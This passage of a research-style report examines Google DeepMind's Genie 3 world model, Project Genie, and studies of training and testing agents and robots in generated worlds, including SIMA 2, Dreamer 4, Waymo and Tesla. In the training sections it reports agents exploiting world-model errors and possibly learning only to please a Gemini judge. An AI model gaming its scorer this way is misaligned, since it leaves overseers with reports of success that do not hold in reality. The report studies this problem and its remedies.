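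The page also advises users who can't control their character in a real-world scene to turn the scene into "a more game-like version" and try again. This tip isn't a measurement, but it suggests that Google's staff have found game-like scenes easier to control. One possible reason is that game videos make up a large share of the training data. Whatever the reason, the pattern is awkward for DeepMind's argument, because a robot or a car will have to work in places that don't look like games.

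### The AGI passage in the launch post

Rivas and colleagues write that DeepMind has a history of making agents for specific environments such as chess and Go, but that "building AGI requires systems that navigate the diversity of the real world". They say DeepMind developed Genie 3 to meet this challenge and to support its "AGI mission".

The contrast with chess and Go is reasonable. A chess program can practice against itself millions of times because other software applies the rules perfectly and with very little computation. No comparable software exists for a kitchen or a busy street. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that games are "a lot easier than the messy real world" when they discussed AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned board games from scratch. He said it remains to be seen whether such techniques will work outside games.

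But the passage doesn't explain how Genie 3 would help build systems that can navigate the world. Those systems are agents, while Genie 3 generates the surroundings that a person or an agent navigates. In August 2025, Google DeepMind called world models a "stepping stone" to AGI because agents could train in them. The launch post includes neither the phrase nor the reason. Without that reason, the two sentences could also mean that a world model should be part of the agent, or that generating a world is a sign of understanding it.

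What the claim says AGI requires also depends on the meaning of "navigate". If it means physically getting around, the claim fits Hassabis's definition of AGI, which includes physical skills, but conflicts with Morris and colleagues' definition, which doesn't require them. If it only means coping with variety, hardly anyone would disagree with the claim, but the claim would give no particular reason to build a model that generates landscapes.

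Google made the AGI claim about Genie 3, not the Project Genie app. Its aims for the app were more modest. Rivas and colleagues present it as a way to learn how people will use world models in AI research and in "generative media". Creative Bloq's *Can Google's Project Genie really 'make Mario and Zelda games'* quotes a similar aim, to "learn more about immersive user experiences" and so advance the company's research. Because the app's users are people, Google can learn much more from it about its customers than about whether agents can acquire skills in a generated world.

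### What Hassabis and the Genie leads said

Hassabis had been more direct a few days earlier at Davos, where he called world models essential for AGI.

The Tech Download's podcast *How DeepMind Plans to Reach AGI Safely* (2026), published on 15 January, covers his view that world models will probably converge with today's large language models. At Davos, he told Kantrowitz that large foundation models (broadly trained systems such as Gemini) would be "the key component" of any AGI, and that the only open question was whether they would be the sole component. If they are, world models can be essential only as part of them. On that reading, Genie is more a place to develop abilities that Gemini will later need than a piece of the final system.

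Hassabis also told Kantrowitz that AGI probably needed one or two more big breakthroughs, and mentioned continual learning (the ability to go on learning after training), better memory, more efficient use of context, and long-term reasoning and planning. World models are clearly connected with planning, as he said himself, but they have no obvious connection with continual learning, a problem that even a flawless version of Genie would leave unsolved.

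At the India AI Impact Summit in February, he returned to continual learning, naming it among the things current systems lack (ANI, 2026). In *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Panda, 2026), he predicts AGI within eight years and expects it to combine the knowledge of foundation models with the planning and reasoning of reinforcement learning. A world model could contribute to such a hybrid, because planning depends on predicting the effects of actions and reinforcement learning needs an environment to practice in. But neither use requires a world that looks good to people. A planner could work with compressed predictions, as the Doom agent did in training.

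In another interview recorded at Davos, Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), Hassabis talks about breaking a distant goal such as AGI into ambitious intermediate ones. His examples are AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Gemini. He leaves out Genie, although he names the company's world model elsewhere in the interview. The omission probably means little, since the list was off the cuff and he told Kantrowitz that world models were among the few projects he was spending his own time on, along with robotics and smart glasses.

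Fruchter and Parker-Holder, who lead the Genie team, made the practical argument for world models in their February interview with Google. Parker-Holder's first example was training agents without the danger and cost of the real world. AGI doesn't come up in the interview. The argument doesn't depend on it, because a safer way to train a warehouse robot would be useful even if general AI turned out to be impossible.

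The other uses they list are for people. Parker-Holder imagines a teacher leading a bored class through ancient Rome and stopping to ask a passer-by what is going on, or someone experiencing a firefighter's job without the danger. Fruchter mentions game designers trying out ideas, filmmakers testing settings, and eventually a new medium between film and game. Much of this is well beyond what Google released. Project Genie has keys for moving, jumping and turning the camera, but none for talking to characters.

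Fruchter also acknowledges that the team is dealing only with what can be seen for now, though he says an observation could include how something feels or smells. This limit matters a great deal for robots. A full milk carton and an empty one look the same from outside, so a robot can tell them apart only by the force it takes to lift them. A model that predicts pictures can show a carton being lifted, but it gives the robot no force to feel. Training in such a world might teach a robot where to reach, but the robot would need another source of practice to learn how hard to grip.

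### What reporters added

The news coverage of Project Genie had three main themes: the path to AGI, simulated worlds for training agents, and a race between companies.

The first theme, the link between world models and AGI, came from Google, but its best-known wording predates the launch. The headline of Mashable's *Meet Project Genie from Google* describes Project Genie as "a world model it calls a stepping stone to AGI". Google had used almost those words the previous August, but about world models in general, not this web app that makes one-minute worlds. The summary under the headline also calls Project Genie a new AI model, although only the app was new and the model dated from the previous summer. Google continued to link world models to AGI after the launch. In June, The Asia Business Daily's *"After LLMs"... Fierce Competition in World Models That Understand the Real World* quoted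 Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, calling world models "a key part of advancing toward AGI".

Google also emphasized simulation for agents, but reviewers of the product gave it the least attention. In PC Gamer, Tyler Wilde asks whether anyone would want to use a perfect version of Genie 3 for entertainment, "setting aside possible research uses". That is a fair choice for a games magazine, but it excludes the use that Parker-Holder put first.

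The talk of a race came mostly from reporters. Rivas and colleagues name no rivals in the launch post. The following week, in *China's Response To Google's Genie*, Osawa presented the Chinese company PixVerse as an upstart trying to keep up with Google. By Osawa's own account, PixVerse had unveiled its real-time world model, R1, a few weeks earlier. R1 therefore came out before Project Genie and could have been a response only to the earlier Genie models. In May, Fortune (2026) discussed Project Genie alongside the start-ups of two prominent researchers, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, and reported that each had raised roughly $1 billion to develop world models.

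Google's executives did encourage this theme when interviewers asked about competition. Hassabis told Fortune that Google was "kind of state of the art" in several kinds of model, including world models. When Kantrowitz asked him at Davos about Anthropic's coding tools, Hassabis praised them, then pointed out that Anthropic concentrates on code and language and makes no image or world models. His remark was about strategy as much as technology, since Google's work on world models would give it an advantage over a leading rival if AGI needs one, but would be an expensive detour that Anthropic avoided if it doesn't.

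### Investors, reviewers and the Nintendo imitations

On Friday 30 January, the day after the launch, shares in several game companies fell sharply. Reuters' *Videogame stocks slide on Google's AI model* (2026) reported that by the afternoon Take-Two Interactive, which makes *Grand Theft Auto*, was down 10%, the online gaming platform Roblox more than 12%, and Unity Software 21%. Quinn, in *Gaming Stocks Slide After Google Unveils AI World Builder*, also reported that the Polish studio CD Projekt Red fell 8%.

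Unity, which fell furthest, sells a game engine, the software developers use to build and run games. The two companies best known for their own games fell least. This pattern would make sense if investors expected AI to replace the tools for making games sooner than the games themselves. Quinn gives a version of this explanation, saying that AI could remove costly bottlenecks in producing big games.

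Project Genie was a poor reason for such a fear, because it produces nothing that a developer could put into a game. Its worlds are responsive video without continuous 3D geometry, as TechSpot points out. As a result, according to a column on TechYes, the user can keep only a recording when the 60 seconds end. Developers need objects with shapes and positions that an engine can load, and a recording contains none.

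People in the games business were unimpressed by the sell-off. Andrew Green, head of Storygrounds, said that it "tells you everything about how little Wall Street understands games", according to PocketGamer.biz's *Google's Project Genie sparks fall in gaming shares*. The consultant Eric Kress questioned Google's record in the industry. Wilde wasn't sure that Project Genie had caused the falls, and thought that investors were acting far too early if it had. The timing makes a connection plausible, but DeepMind had already shown what Genie 3 could do in August, and the launch only added access. The share prices are evidence of what investors feared, but not much evidence of how close the model is to replacing anything.

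Most reviewers treated Project Genie as a game and found it a bad one. The TechYes columnist could do little except wander around and thought the worlds were hardly ever interesting. PC Gamer quotes The Verge's verdict that the result was "much worse than an actual handcrafted video game", and reports that one of The Verge's worlds failed to stay consistent. HotHardware called Project Genie an impressive technical achievement, especially compared with AI imitations of Doom and Minecraft that keep almost no track of their surroundings. These judgments are compatible, because HotHardware was comparing Genie with earlier world models, while The Verge was comparing it with games that people had spent years making.

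Google had done a lot to encourage the comparison with games. The launch post mentions robotics once, in a list, and spends much more space on characters, points of view and the gallery. The controls are the ones computer games have used for decades. Several testers began by recreating games they already knew.

Kotaku reported that Jay Peters of The Verge, who had early access, produced playable imitations of *Super Mario 64* and *The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild*, and a strange mixture of two *Metroid Prime* games. Nintendo Life's *Google's 'Project Genie' Is Basically A Massive Plagiarism Tool* (2026) reported that shortly before Peters published, Project Genie began refusing to generate worlds based on *Super Mario 64*, citing the "interests of third-party content providers". Other users still posted clips with Mario, Link and Sega's Shadow the Hedgehog. ScreenHub's *Google's Project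 Genie AI game creation tool is already sparking copyright takedowns* found no sign of specific safeguards against copyrighted material.

When Peters made Link jump in the Zelda imitation, he didn't expect Link to open a paraglider. He suggests that Genie had learned this from many videos in which players of *Breath of the Wild* jump and then glide forward. He had also learned that the training data came mainly from publicly available web material. Google had disclosed slightly less than that in August.

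If Peters is right, Genie worked as a world model should. Nobody programmed the paraglider, but in videos of *Breath of the Wild*, a glide often follows a jump. Hassabis treats the ability to generate something as a sign of understanding it, so for him the example is encouraging, because Genie connected an action with a consequence that suits the setting. But the rule it learned comes from one game. Anyone who wants to train a robot in a generated warehouse needs to know whether it follows the rules of real warehouses or just patterns from videos that look similar, and they can't tell from how convincing it looks.

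Only some of the reviewers' complaints would matter to a robotics team. Dull worlds wouldn't, because an agent doesn't get bored. The slow response to the controls may also be harmless if the delay comes from sending video over the internet, because an agent running next to the model wouldn't have that delay. If the delay is in the model's own predictions, an agent would learn the wrong timing. The more serious problems are that characters stop following the controls, places change, and there is little to do but walk around. For example, an agent that presses "left" and goes right will learn something false about its own actions.

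In May, *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View* (Rivas, Herbert and Segaran, 2026) called Genie "a foundational tool for research" that helps agents learn, and mentioned its use by Waymo, the self-driving car company. The same post announced that Project Genie was open to Ultra subscribers around the world. Subscribers still had to steer it by hand, since Google's help page describes only keyboard controls and no way to connect an agent. They could therefore find many faults in Genie's worlds, but they couldn't test whether an agent learns anything in them that works elsewhere.

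## Training and testing agents in generated worlds, 2025 to 2026

Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities have connected agents to generated worlds and measured what the agents learned, which Project Genie's subscribers couldn't do. Their studies test the most concrete part of DeepMind's claim, that agents can train in such worlds.

Three claims about agents in generated worlds each need their own evidence: that an agent can follow instructions there, that it can get better at its tasks by practicing there, and that the improvement carries over to the real world. In 2025, DeepMind published evidence that agents can follow instructions and improve in Genie 3's worlds. The evidence of improvement on real robots comes mainly from university groups, which used smaller world models trained on recordings of robots.

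### The training loop

The fullest description of the loop comes from the SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, a paper about the second version of the SIMA agent. With Genie 3 as the environment, one round works like this:

1. Genie 3 generates a world from a text description or an opening image, for example a street with a candy store.
2. A task setter chooses a goal, such as finding a lollipop. In the full version of the method, a Gemini model does this by looking at the current scene and proposing something the agent can probably achieve.
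3. The agent acts. It receives the latest frames and returns key presses and mouse movements, and Genie 3 generates the next frames in response.
4. A judge, also a Gemini model, receives a video of the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counts as a success.
5. The team trains the agent on the scored attempts, which makes it more likely to repeat what scored well. Then the loop starts again.

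A short program can check a conventional game's records to see whether an agent has gathered wood. A generated world, such as a candy store, has no such records, so the judge must rely on the video alone. The SIMA Team therefore wrote a scoring guide that covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. They adjusted the guide until its scores matched people's preferences between pairs of attempts in a small test set.

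Many robotics studies update the agent by comparing several attempts at the same task. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, let a robot controller try each task eight times in a generated scene. OpenAI's GPT-4o then gives each attempt a reward, r, of 1 for success or 0 for failure. From these rewards they calculate how much better or worse than its group each attempt was:

A = (r − μ) / σ

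Here μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of the eight attempts succeed, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.46, so A is 1.62 for each success and −0.54 for each failure. If all eight fail, their rewards are identical and the controller learns nothing. The method therefore works only if the controller already succeeds sometimes.

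By the same arithmetic, a single wrong prediction can misdirect training. Suppose all eight attempts would fail on a real robot, but in one of them the world model shows a cup sticking to a gripper that missed it. That attempt gets +2.47, more than either of the real successes in the previous example, so training pushes the controller hardest toward a movement that works only because the model is wrong. The same thing happens when a judge mistakes a failure for a success.

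Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, show a case in which the world model generated a successful grasp but the real robot failed. They blame the usual build-up of small errors from frame to frame, and also the training itself, which leads the controller to make movements that were rare in the model's training data. This is hard to avoid, because training is meant to change what the controller does. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in the situations that only the changed controller reaches. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), another survey, calls the resulting failure "model exploitation". Ha and Schmidhuber met this problem in Doom and reduced it by adding randomness.

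Jiang and colleagues instead start many of the practice attempts close to the critical moment, such as just before the gripper closes, so the world model has less time to go wrong. They also collect new recordings from the improved controller and retrain the world model on them. *HaWMPO* (2026) describes a method that estimates which stretches of a generated attempt are unreliable and gives them less weight in training.

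### SIMA in Genie 3's worlds

In August 2025, Parker-Holder and Fruchter reported trials that tested only whether a SIMA agent could act in generated worlds. The Genie team wanted to know whether the worlds would be suitable for training agents in future, though they did not train the agent in them. They published examples of the agent reaching its goals, but no success rate.

DeepMind made SIMA 2 by training a small Gemini model further on recordings of people playing video games, and then by trial and error in the games. Like a human player, it sees only the picture on the screen. Across its ten training environments, it succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA. With careful prompting but no training on gameplay, an ordinary small Gemini model succeeded at only 3.2% of the tasks, and the larger Pro model at 7.0%. These results give DeepMind's argument some support, because they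 show that a model trained on language and images also needs experience of acting to do well in a 3D world. But SIMA 2 got most of that experience from human players in ordinary games, not from generated worlds.

The SIMA Team then put the agent into photorealistic Genie 3 worlds, although it had trained only in games and research environments. It could navigate to particular places and objects in towns and natural landscapes. The team gives examples but no success rate. According to NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius of New York University, who was not involved, called SIMA 2 an interesting result and said earlier attempts to train one system on many games had not succeeded. He was open to the idea that it could help with robotics but said the real world is "both harder and easier than video games".

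The more important experiment tested whether the agent could improve through practice. The team first tried the training loop in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had never played. The agent initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of practice, it succeeded at all of them, and its average score passed that of people with hours of experience in the game. A Gemini model gave these scores, so the agent might have learned only how to get high scores from that model. However, the agent also improved on a measure that did not depend on Gemini's scoring. Players have to make tools and buildings in a certain order, and the improved agent got much further along this sequence than the original one, far enough to build a shelter within an hour.

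For the Genie 3 experiment, the SIMA Team trained the agent in generated urban worlds and held out natural ones for testing. Most of the tasks involved finding and reaching something. In the urban worlds, the agent improved at nearly every task, often by 25 points or more on the judge's 100-point scale. In the natural worlds, it beat the original agent at most tasks, such as walking to a red mushroom. The team calls this a "preliminary working example" of an agent learning inside a universal world model.

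This is the best published evidence that an agent can improve in Genie 3's worlds. Because the agent practiced in streets and was tested in forests, it probably hadn't just memorized particular places. But Genie 3 generated both the practice and test worlds, and the same judge scored both. If Genie 3 tends to make an object appear when an agent walks toward its usual location, the agent could learn to walk there without looking. That habit would work in a generated forest as well as in a generated street, but not in a real one. In ASKA, an agent that only looked successful would have failed to progress through the game. The Genie 3 experiment had no comparable check, and the paper includes no test on a robot.

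The training also weakened the model's performance on other tasks. SIMA 2 scored 8.4% lower than the original Gemini model on a coding test, 15.4% lower on competition mathematics and 19.5% lower on difficult science questions. The SIMA Team describes the losses as modest, and the agent did keep most of its abilities. For a project that aims at general intelligence, though, it is a drawback if a model has to lose nearly a fifth of its science score to learn to move around.

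### Dreamer 4: from a learned Minecraft to the real game

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained an agent called Dreamer 4 inside a learned model of Minecraft and then tested it in the real game. The Genie 3 experiment had no such test outside the generated world. The researchers also work at Google DeepMind, but their model is separate from Genie and simulates only Minecraft.

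Hafner and colleagues started with 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players, including every key press and mouse movement. A model with 2 billion parameters learned from these recordings to predict the next frames. The researchers then trained the same network to choose actions as the players had, and to predict rewards from events logged in the recordings, such as obtaining an item. Finally, the agent, which never played the actual game during training, practiced by trial and error in generated sequences that began at recorded moments.

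Two of their precautions address the risk that the agent will exploit the model. They penalized the agent for straying too far from how the human players behaved, which also kept it closer to situations the model had learned to predict. They also trained the model's predictions on ordinary play rather than on selected successful clips, because a model trained mostly on successes will predict too many of them.

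The task was to find a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. The player has to collect wood, make a series of better tools and dig deep underground. Hafner and colleagues ran 1,000 hour-long test games in new random worlds and gave the agent a fixed list of intermediate goals. The agent made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of games, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%.

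Dreamer 4 was the first agent to get a diamond after learning only from recordings. Its success rate of seven in a thousand is enough to show that this is possible, but its results with the iron pickaxe are better evidence that practice in the model helped. Hafner and colleagues also built an agent on Gemma 3, a general model for images and text, and trained it by imitation. That agent made an iron pickaxe in only 11% of games. They also tested Dreamer 4 before and after it practiced in generated sequences, and found that the practice made it faster and more successful and helped most with the hardest items.

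Dreamer 4 succeeded partly because its learned model of Minecraft was unusually accurate. Hafner and colleagues had a person attempt 16 tasks inside several world models, including building a wall and riding a boat. The person completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model, 5 in the larger version of Oasis, and none in two smaller rival models. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to add large structures that the player hadn't built. Dreamer 4's model had a memory of only 9.6 seconds, much shorter than Genie 3's, but it was good enough for the agent to practice in.

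Hafner and colleagues couldn't include Genie 3 in this comparison because, they write, it accepts only camera movements and one general "interact" button, while Minecraft requires many different actions. The researchers, who work at the company that made Genie 3, wrote less than two months after its announcement that models like it still struggle with the precise physics of handling objects, which limits their usefulness for training agents.

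Another of the team's experiments suggests how a later system might combine Genie 3's variety of places with the wide range of actions in Dreamer 4's model. The team trained the model on all the video but gave it the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours. It still gained 85% of the accuracy that the full set of actions would have given, as measured by PSNR, the measure of image similarity used for Genie 1. A model could perhaps learn about the world in general from ordinary video, and how to control a particular robot from a much smaller set of recordings.

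However, moving an agent from a learned simulation of Minecraft to the real game is a much smaller step than moving one from any simulator to a robot. Every copy of Minecraft follows the same rules, and the training recordings came from the same game in which the agent was tested.

### The simulation-to-reality gap

Agents trained in a simulation usually do worse in the real world, a problem roboticists call the simulation-to-reality gap. Some of the gap comes from differences in how lighting and surfaces look, and some comes from inaccurate physics. For example, if a simulated mug has slightly too much friction, a robot can learn a grip that lets the real mug slip.

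The gap between simulation and reality is an old problem with physics simulators, in which programmers write the rules of motion and supply a 3D model of every object. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) describes a recent example, in which a controller was trained on about 800 simulated demonstrations per task and no real ones, then tested on a real robot arm. It succeeded in only 35% of attempts on average, but this was still better than comparison controllers that had a different design and were trained on 10 or 50 real demonstrations.

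A common remedy is domain randomization, in which engineers vary the simulated colors, lighting, weights and friction so widely that real conditions are likely to fall within the range the robot has practiced on. Sharma and colleagues credit such methods with notable success in teaching robots to walk and to handle rigid objects. Cloth, food and liquids are much harder because they change shape in ways that are difficult to write down as rules.

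Generated worlds avoid some of these problems and introduce others:

| | Physics simulator | Generated world |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a new scene | High: people have to make or collect 3D models and adjust their properties | Low: an image and an instruction can be enough |
| Cost of running it | Usually low for rigid objects | High: large models may need many graphics chips for one scene |
| Variety | Limited to objects and materials that somebody has modelled | Wide, but only near what the training videos cover |
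| Appearance | Often visibly artificial | Close to real video |
| Accuracy | Consistent, but friction, weight and soft materials are approximations | Learned from real motion, but objects can appear, vanish or double when touched |
| Judging success | A program can check the exact positions | A person or another AI model has to judge from the video |

Generated worlds reduce the skilled labor needed to build a simulation but require more computing. According to *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), experts can need months to make a physics simulator look enough like the real scene. Sharma and colleagues did not need that work for a new scene, but their training used four high-end graphics chips for one to two days.

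Physics simulators are still good at some of the jobs proposed for generated worlds. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) tested five robot controllers in a conventional simulator and then on a real arm, in surroundings that did not appear in the training data. The simulator ranked all five in the right order but was less reliable about the size of the differences. The best controller, which combines a language model with the second-best one, had a statistically clear lead in simulation. On the real arm, it succeeded in 29 of 45 attempts, against 24 for the second-best, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

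### Robots that practiced in generated worlds

Robots have benefited from practice in learned models for some years. *World Models: A Comprehensive Survey* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that learned to walk in about an hour, using a world model built entirely from the robot's own sensor data. Unlike that model, which covered one robot and one skill, the video models used in the 2026 studies cover many tasks.

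World-Gymnast is the most direct comparison of a world model with a physics simulator for training robots. Sharma and colleagues started with a controller that had learned from human demonstrations. They trained one copy further in a video world model, itself trained on robot recordings, and another in SIMPLER, a physics simulator designed to match the same kind of robot. They then tested each copy on real robots, with 50 attempts per task.

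| Real-robot success rate | Demonstrations only | Plus practice in SIMPLER | Plus practice in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |
| Average | 28.5% | 45% | 67.5% |

This shows that the improvement carries over to real hardware, and on three of the four tasks, practice in the world model worked better. The world model was at a disadvantage in one way, because SIMPLER included digital copies of the test scenes, while the practice in the world model did not include the test tasks. However, the two copies of the controller received different kinds of reward. In SIMPLER, the controller succeeded so rarely at first that Sharma and colleagues had to give it credit for partial progress. The paper's headline figure,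 an 18-fold improvement over demonstrations alone, comes from the blue sink, where the starting point was 4%. The average improvement was 2.4-fold, which is still large for four simple tasks on a table.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether more varied practice helps, the idea behind DeepMind's "unlimited curriculum". They used Google's image editor to add distracting objects to the starting images, wrote new instructions for existing scenes, and added five more tasks. The success rate rose from 74% to between 78% and 81%, but they measured this inside the world model, not on a robot, and the margins of error partly overlap.

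In another experiment, the researchers gave the controller a picture of the real test scene and let it practice there in the world model before the test. Its success rate at closing the drawer rose from 62% to 100%, but it generally got worse at its other tasks. A household robot could use this method to rehearse in a generated copy of an unfamiliar kitchen. But the world model failed when the opening picture was too different from its training data, so it might fail if the kitchen were too unfamiliar.

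How much a robot gains from a world model depends on whether the model can predict failure. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined this with a robot arm that stacked blocks, opened books, wiped a whiteboard, scooped snacks and drew circles. They took 50 short recordings of the arm handling an object, fed the same movements into the world model, and compared the generated outcomes with the real ones.

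| Real outcome | Shown as a success by a model trained on expert demonstrations | Shown as a success after training on the robot's own attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 successes | 28 | 26 |
| 20 failures | 11 | 1 |

Experts rarely fail, so a model trained only on their demonstrations has few examples of failures such as a dropped block. That model showed more than half of the real failures as successes. If a robot actually succeeded in one attempt out of five, then at these error rates the model would show success in about 63% of attempts, and about 70% of those successes would be false. With the robot's own attempts added to its training data, the model would show success in about 21% of attempts, and about a fifth of those would be false. Guo and colleagues train the controller on the generated attempts that a judge accepts as successes, so false successes like these would enter its training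 data.

After two rounds of collecting real attempts, retraining the world model and generating new practice data, the robot arm's success rate had risen by 39.2 percentage points. Guo and colleagues attribute 11.6 points of this to the generated attempts. Most of the improvement therefore came from the robot's real attempts, about 500 across both rounds and all five kinds of task. When the team left the real successes out of the final training for the hardest task, drawing a circle, performance fell.

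A robot can also record its own failures with little human help. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) let a robot arm play with objects for up to eight hours at a time, including overnight. An AI model generated tasks from images of the table and varied their wording to make the robot behave less predictably. A world model trained on six hours of this play was more accurate than one trained on six hours of human demonstrations, especially for events such as missed grasps and sliding objects. Training a controller inside the world model then improved its success rate on the real robot by up to 65%.

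Jiang and colleagues measured how much more a robot controller learns from real experience when that experience is used to build a world model for it to practice in. They used LIBERO, a set of robot tasks in a physics simulator, to stand in for the real world, and allowed every method 2,500 attempts per group of tasks. A controller that had seen one demonstration of each task succeeded 40.5% of the time. Learning directly from the attempts raised this to 44.6%. Using the same number of attempts to build a world model, then having the controller practice in it, raised the success rate to 69.5%. They also report gains on several kinds of real robot.

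In these studies, a world model makes each hour of real experience more useful but does not replace it. The studies used models trained on recordings of robot arms, often the same type of arm as in the test, and most retrained the model on that arm's own attempts. None started with a world generated from a one-sentence description. The results are therefore good evidence for training robots in learned simulators generally, but much weaker evidence for training them in Genie's worlds, because Genie 3 learned from general video.

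### Testing robots and cars

A generated world can also be useful for testing an agent trained elsewhere. This is less demanding than training an agent in the generated world, because the agent has had no chance to learn the model's flaws and exploit them.

Choromanski and colleagues at DeepMind tried this with Veo 2, a video model, rather than Genie. They trained it further on recordings of a two-armed robot so that, given an opening picture and a series of planned arm positions, it could generate what the robot's four cameras would record. They compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics controller on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into a lunch bag. Each generated test lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether the robot had succeeded. The team checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials.

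To measure whether the generated tests put the controllers in the right order, they calculated a ranking error. For each controller i, they looked for any other controller j that the model had placed on the wrong side of it, and took the largest real difference between such a pair:

ranking error = average over i of the largest |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| among wrongly ordered pairs

R is the real success rate. Suppose three controllers really succeed 40%, 50% and 80% of the time, and the model wrongly ranks the 40% controller above the 50% one. Those two contribute 0.10 each and the third contributes nothing, so the average error is about 0.07. The error from misranking two controllers is larger when their real success rates are further apart.

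The model ranked the eight controllers accurately in familiar scenes. The team then used an image editor to add unfamiliar objects or change the background, and built the same scenes in the laboratory to check the model's predictions. The model correctly predicted that the controllers' performance would suffer least from distracting objects, more from a new background, and most from having to pick up an unfamiliar object. The ranking error for this comparison was 0.06. The model was worse at telling controllers apart when they had to handle unfamiliar objects, because all of them did badly.

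The model ranked the controllers in the right order, but the success rates it predicted were too low throughout. An engineer could use such a test to choose between two controllers, but not to decide whether the better one was reliable enough to sell. The model also sometimes made an object appear from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. The eight-second videos are short, and Choromanski and colleagues describe consistent video of a minute or more, from several cameras, as a future goal.

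The most persuasive use was in safety tests, which revealed dangerous behavior that would have been risky to look for with real people. In one generated scene, the robot was told to quickly grab a red block near a person's hand, and its gripper touched the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop while a pair of scissors was still on it. Choromanski and colleagues repeated both scenes with real robots and props, and the robots made the same mistakes.

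Self-driving cars have the same need on a larger scale, since the most dangerous situations are too rare or too risky to stage. In February 2026, Waymo, which like DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company, announced the Waymo World Model, a version of Genie 3 adapted for driving (Waymo, 2026). Waymo's cars rely on both cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and can't be tested properly with only one, so Waymo trained the model further to generate matching lidar data for each scene.

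Engineers can change how the car drives in a simulated scene, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead where it actually gave way. They can also move other vehicles, alter the road layout, change the traffic lights, or describe a change in words, such as snow or nightfall. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, a truck facing the wrong way and an elephant on the road. A spokeswoman told TTNews that traditional simulators are limited by the data a company's cars have collected, while the new one can show situations the fleet has never encountered. Waymo says the model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation with lidar. A more efficient version handles longer scenes.

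Waymo's use of Genie 3 is the most practical one that Google's companies have described, and it shows that an existing driving system can act in the generated scenes. Waymo published no evidence that practicing in these scenes improved the system or made it drive better on real roads. The Decoder pointed out that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Waymo's cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, and billions more in simulation, but the simulated miles don't measure the new model's accuracy.

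Waymo could test the model on ordinary traffic by giving it the first seconds of a recorded drive and comparing the video and lidar it generates with what the car's sensors recorded next. Waymo probably has no recording of an elephant on the road to use for the same test. The model may have learned from videos what elephants look like, but few of those videos can show how an elephant reacts when a car brakes in front of it.

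## Other companies building world models, 2025 to 2026

Google, Tesla, xAI, World Labs and others use the term "world model" for quite different systems, though press coverage tends to put them in a single race. Tesla's system is the closest to the one Waymo made from Genie 3, because engineers use both to test driving software.

### Tesla and xAI

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, presented the company's "neural world simulator" at a computer-vision conference in October 2025. Tesla has a vast store of recordings from customers' cars, but each recording only shows what the cameras saw as the car was actually driven. If the recorded car kept going at 20 meters per second and new software would have braked at 4 meters per second squared, the braking car would be 8 meters behind the recorded one after two seconds, and the recording would show the road from the wrong place. Tesla's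 simulator uses recent frames and the new software's steering and braking to generate what the car's eight cameras would see next. The eight views must be consistent, so that a truck leaving one camera's view appears in the next.

Tesla's cars, unlike Waymo's, drive without lidar, so generated video covers most of what the software needs.

According to Elluswamy, Tesla can replay old situations with new software and create dangerous variations of them. He showed videos of the simulator but gave no error rates, which matter because crashes are rare in recordings of ordinary driving. If Tesla's simulator is as biased toward success as the robot model that Guo and colleagues trained only on expert demonstrations, it will make new software look safer than it is.

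Elluswamy also said that the method carries over to Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, and showed generated views of the robot moving through a factory. Walking down an aisle is fairly similar to driving, but assembling parts also requires the robot to control dozens of joints and judge how hard to grip. He argued for the simulator as a way to make cars and robots work, not as a way to reach AGI.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, also founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that xAI was developing world models and had hired two researchers, Zeeshan Patel and Ethan He, from the chipmaker Nvidia. According to The Week (2025), they had worked on world models for Omniverse, Nvidia's simulation platform. xAI wanted to generate interactive 3D environments for video games. The Daily Star's *xAI hires Nvidia researchers for 'world model' AI development*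 says the plans also included AI systems for robots.

These reports of xAI's plans relied on unnamed sources and did not specify whether the company would generate video or 3D scenes. Players could explore generated video directly, but developers need 3D scenes to edit a level and add rules. Musk had separately promised that xAI's studio would release a "great AI-generated game" before the end of 2026. Such a game wouldn't necessarily contain a world model, since language and image models can already write a game's code and draw its artwork.

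In February 2026, after those reports, Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI. Tesla had agreed shortly before to invest about $2 billion in xAI, so Tesla and xAI are closer to being partners than rivals.

### World Labs and spatial intelligence

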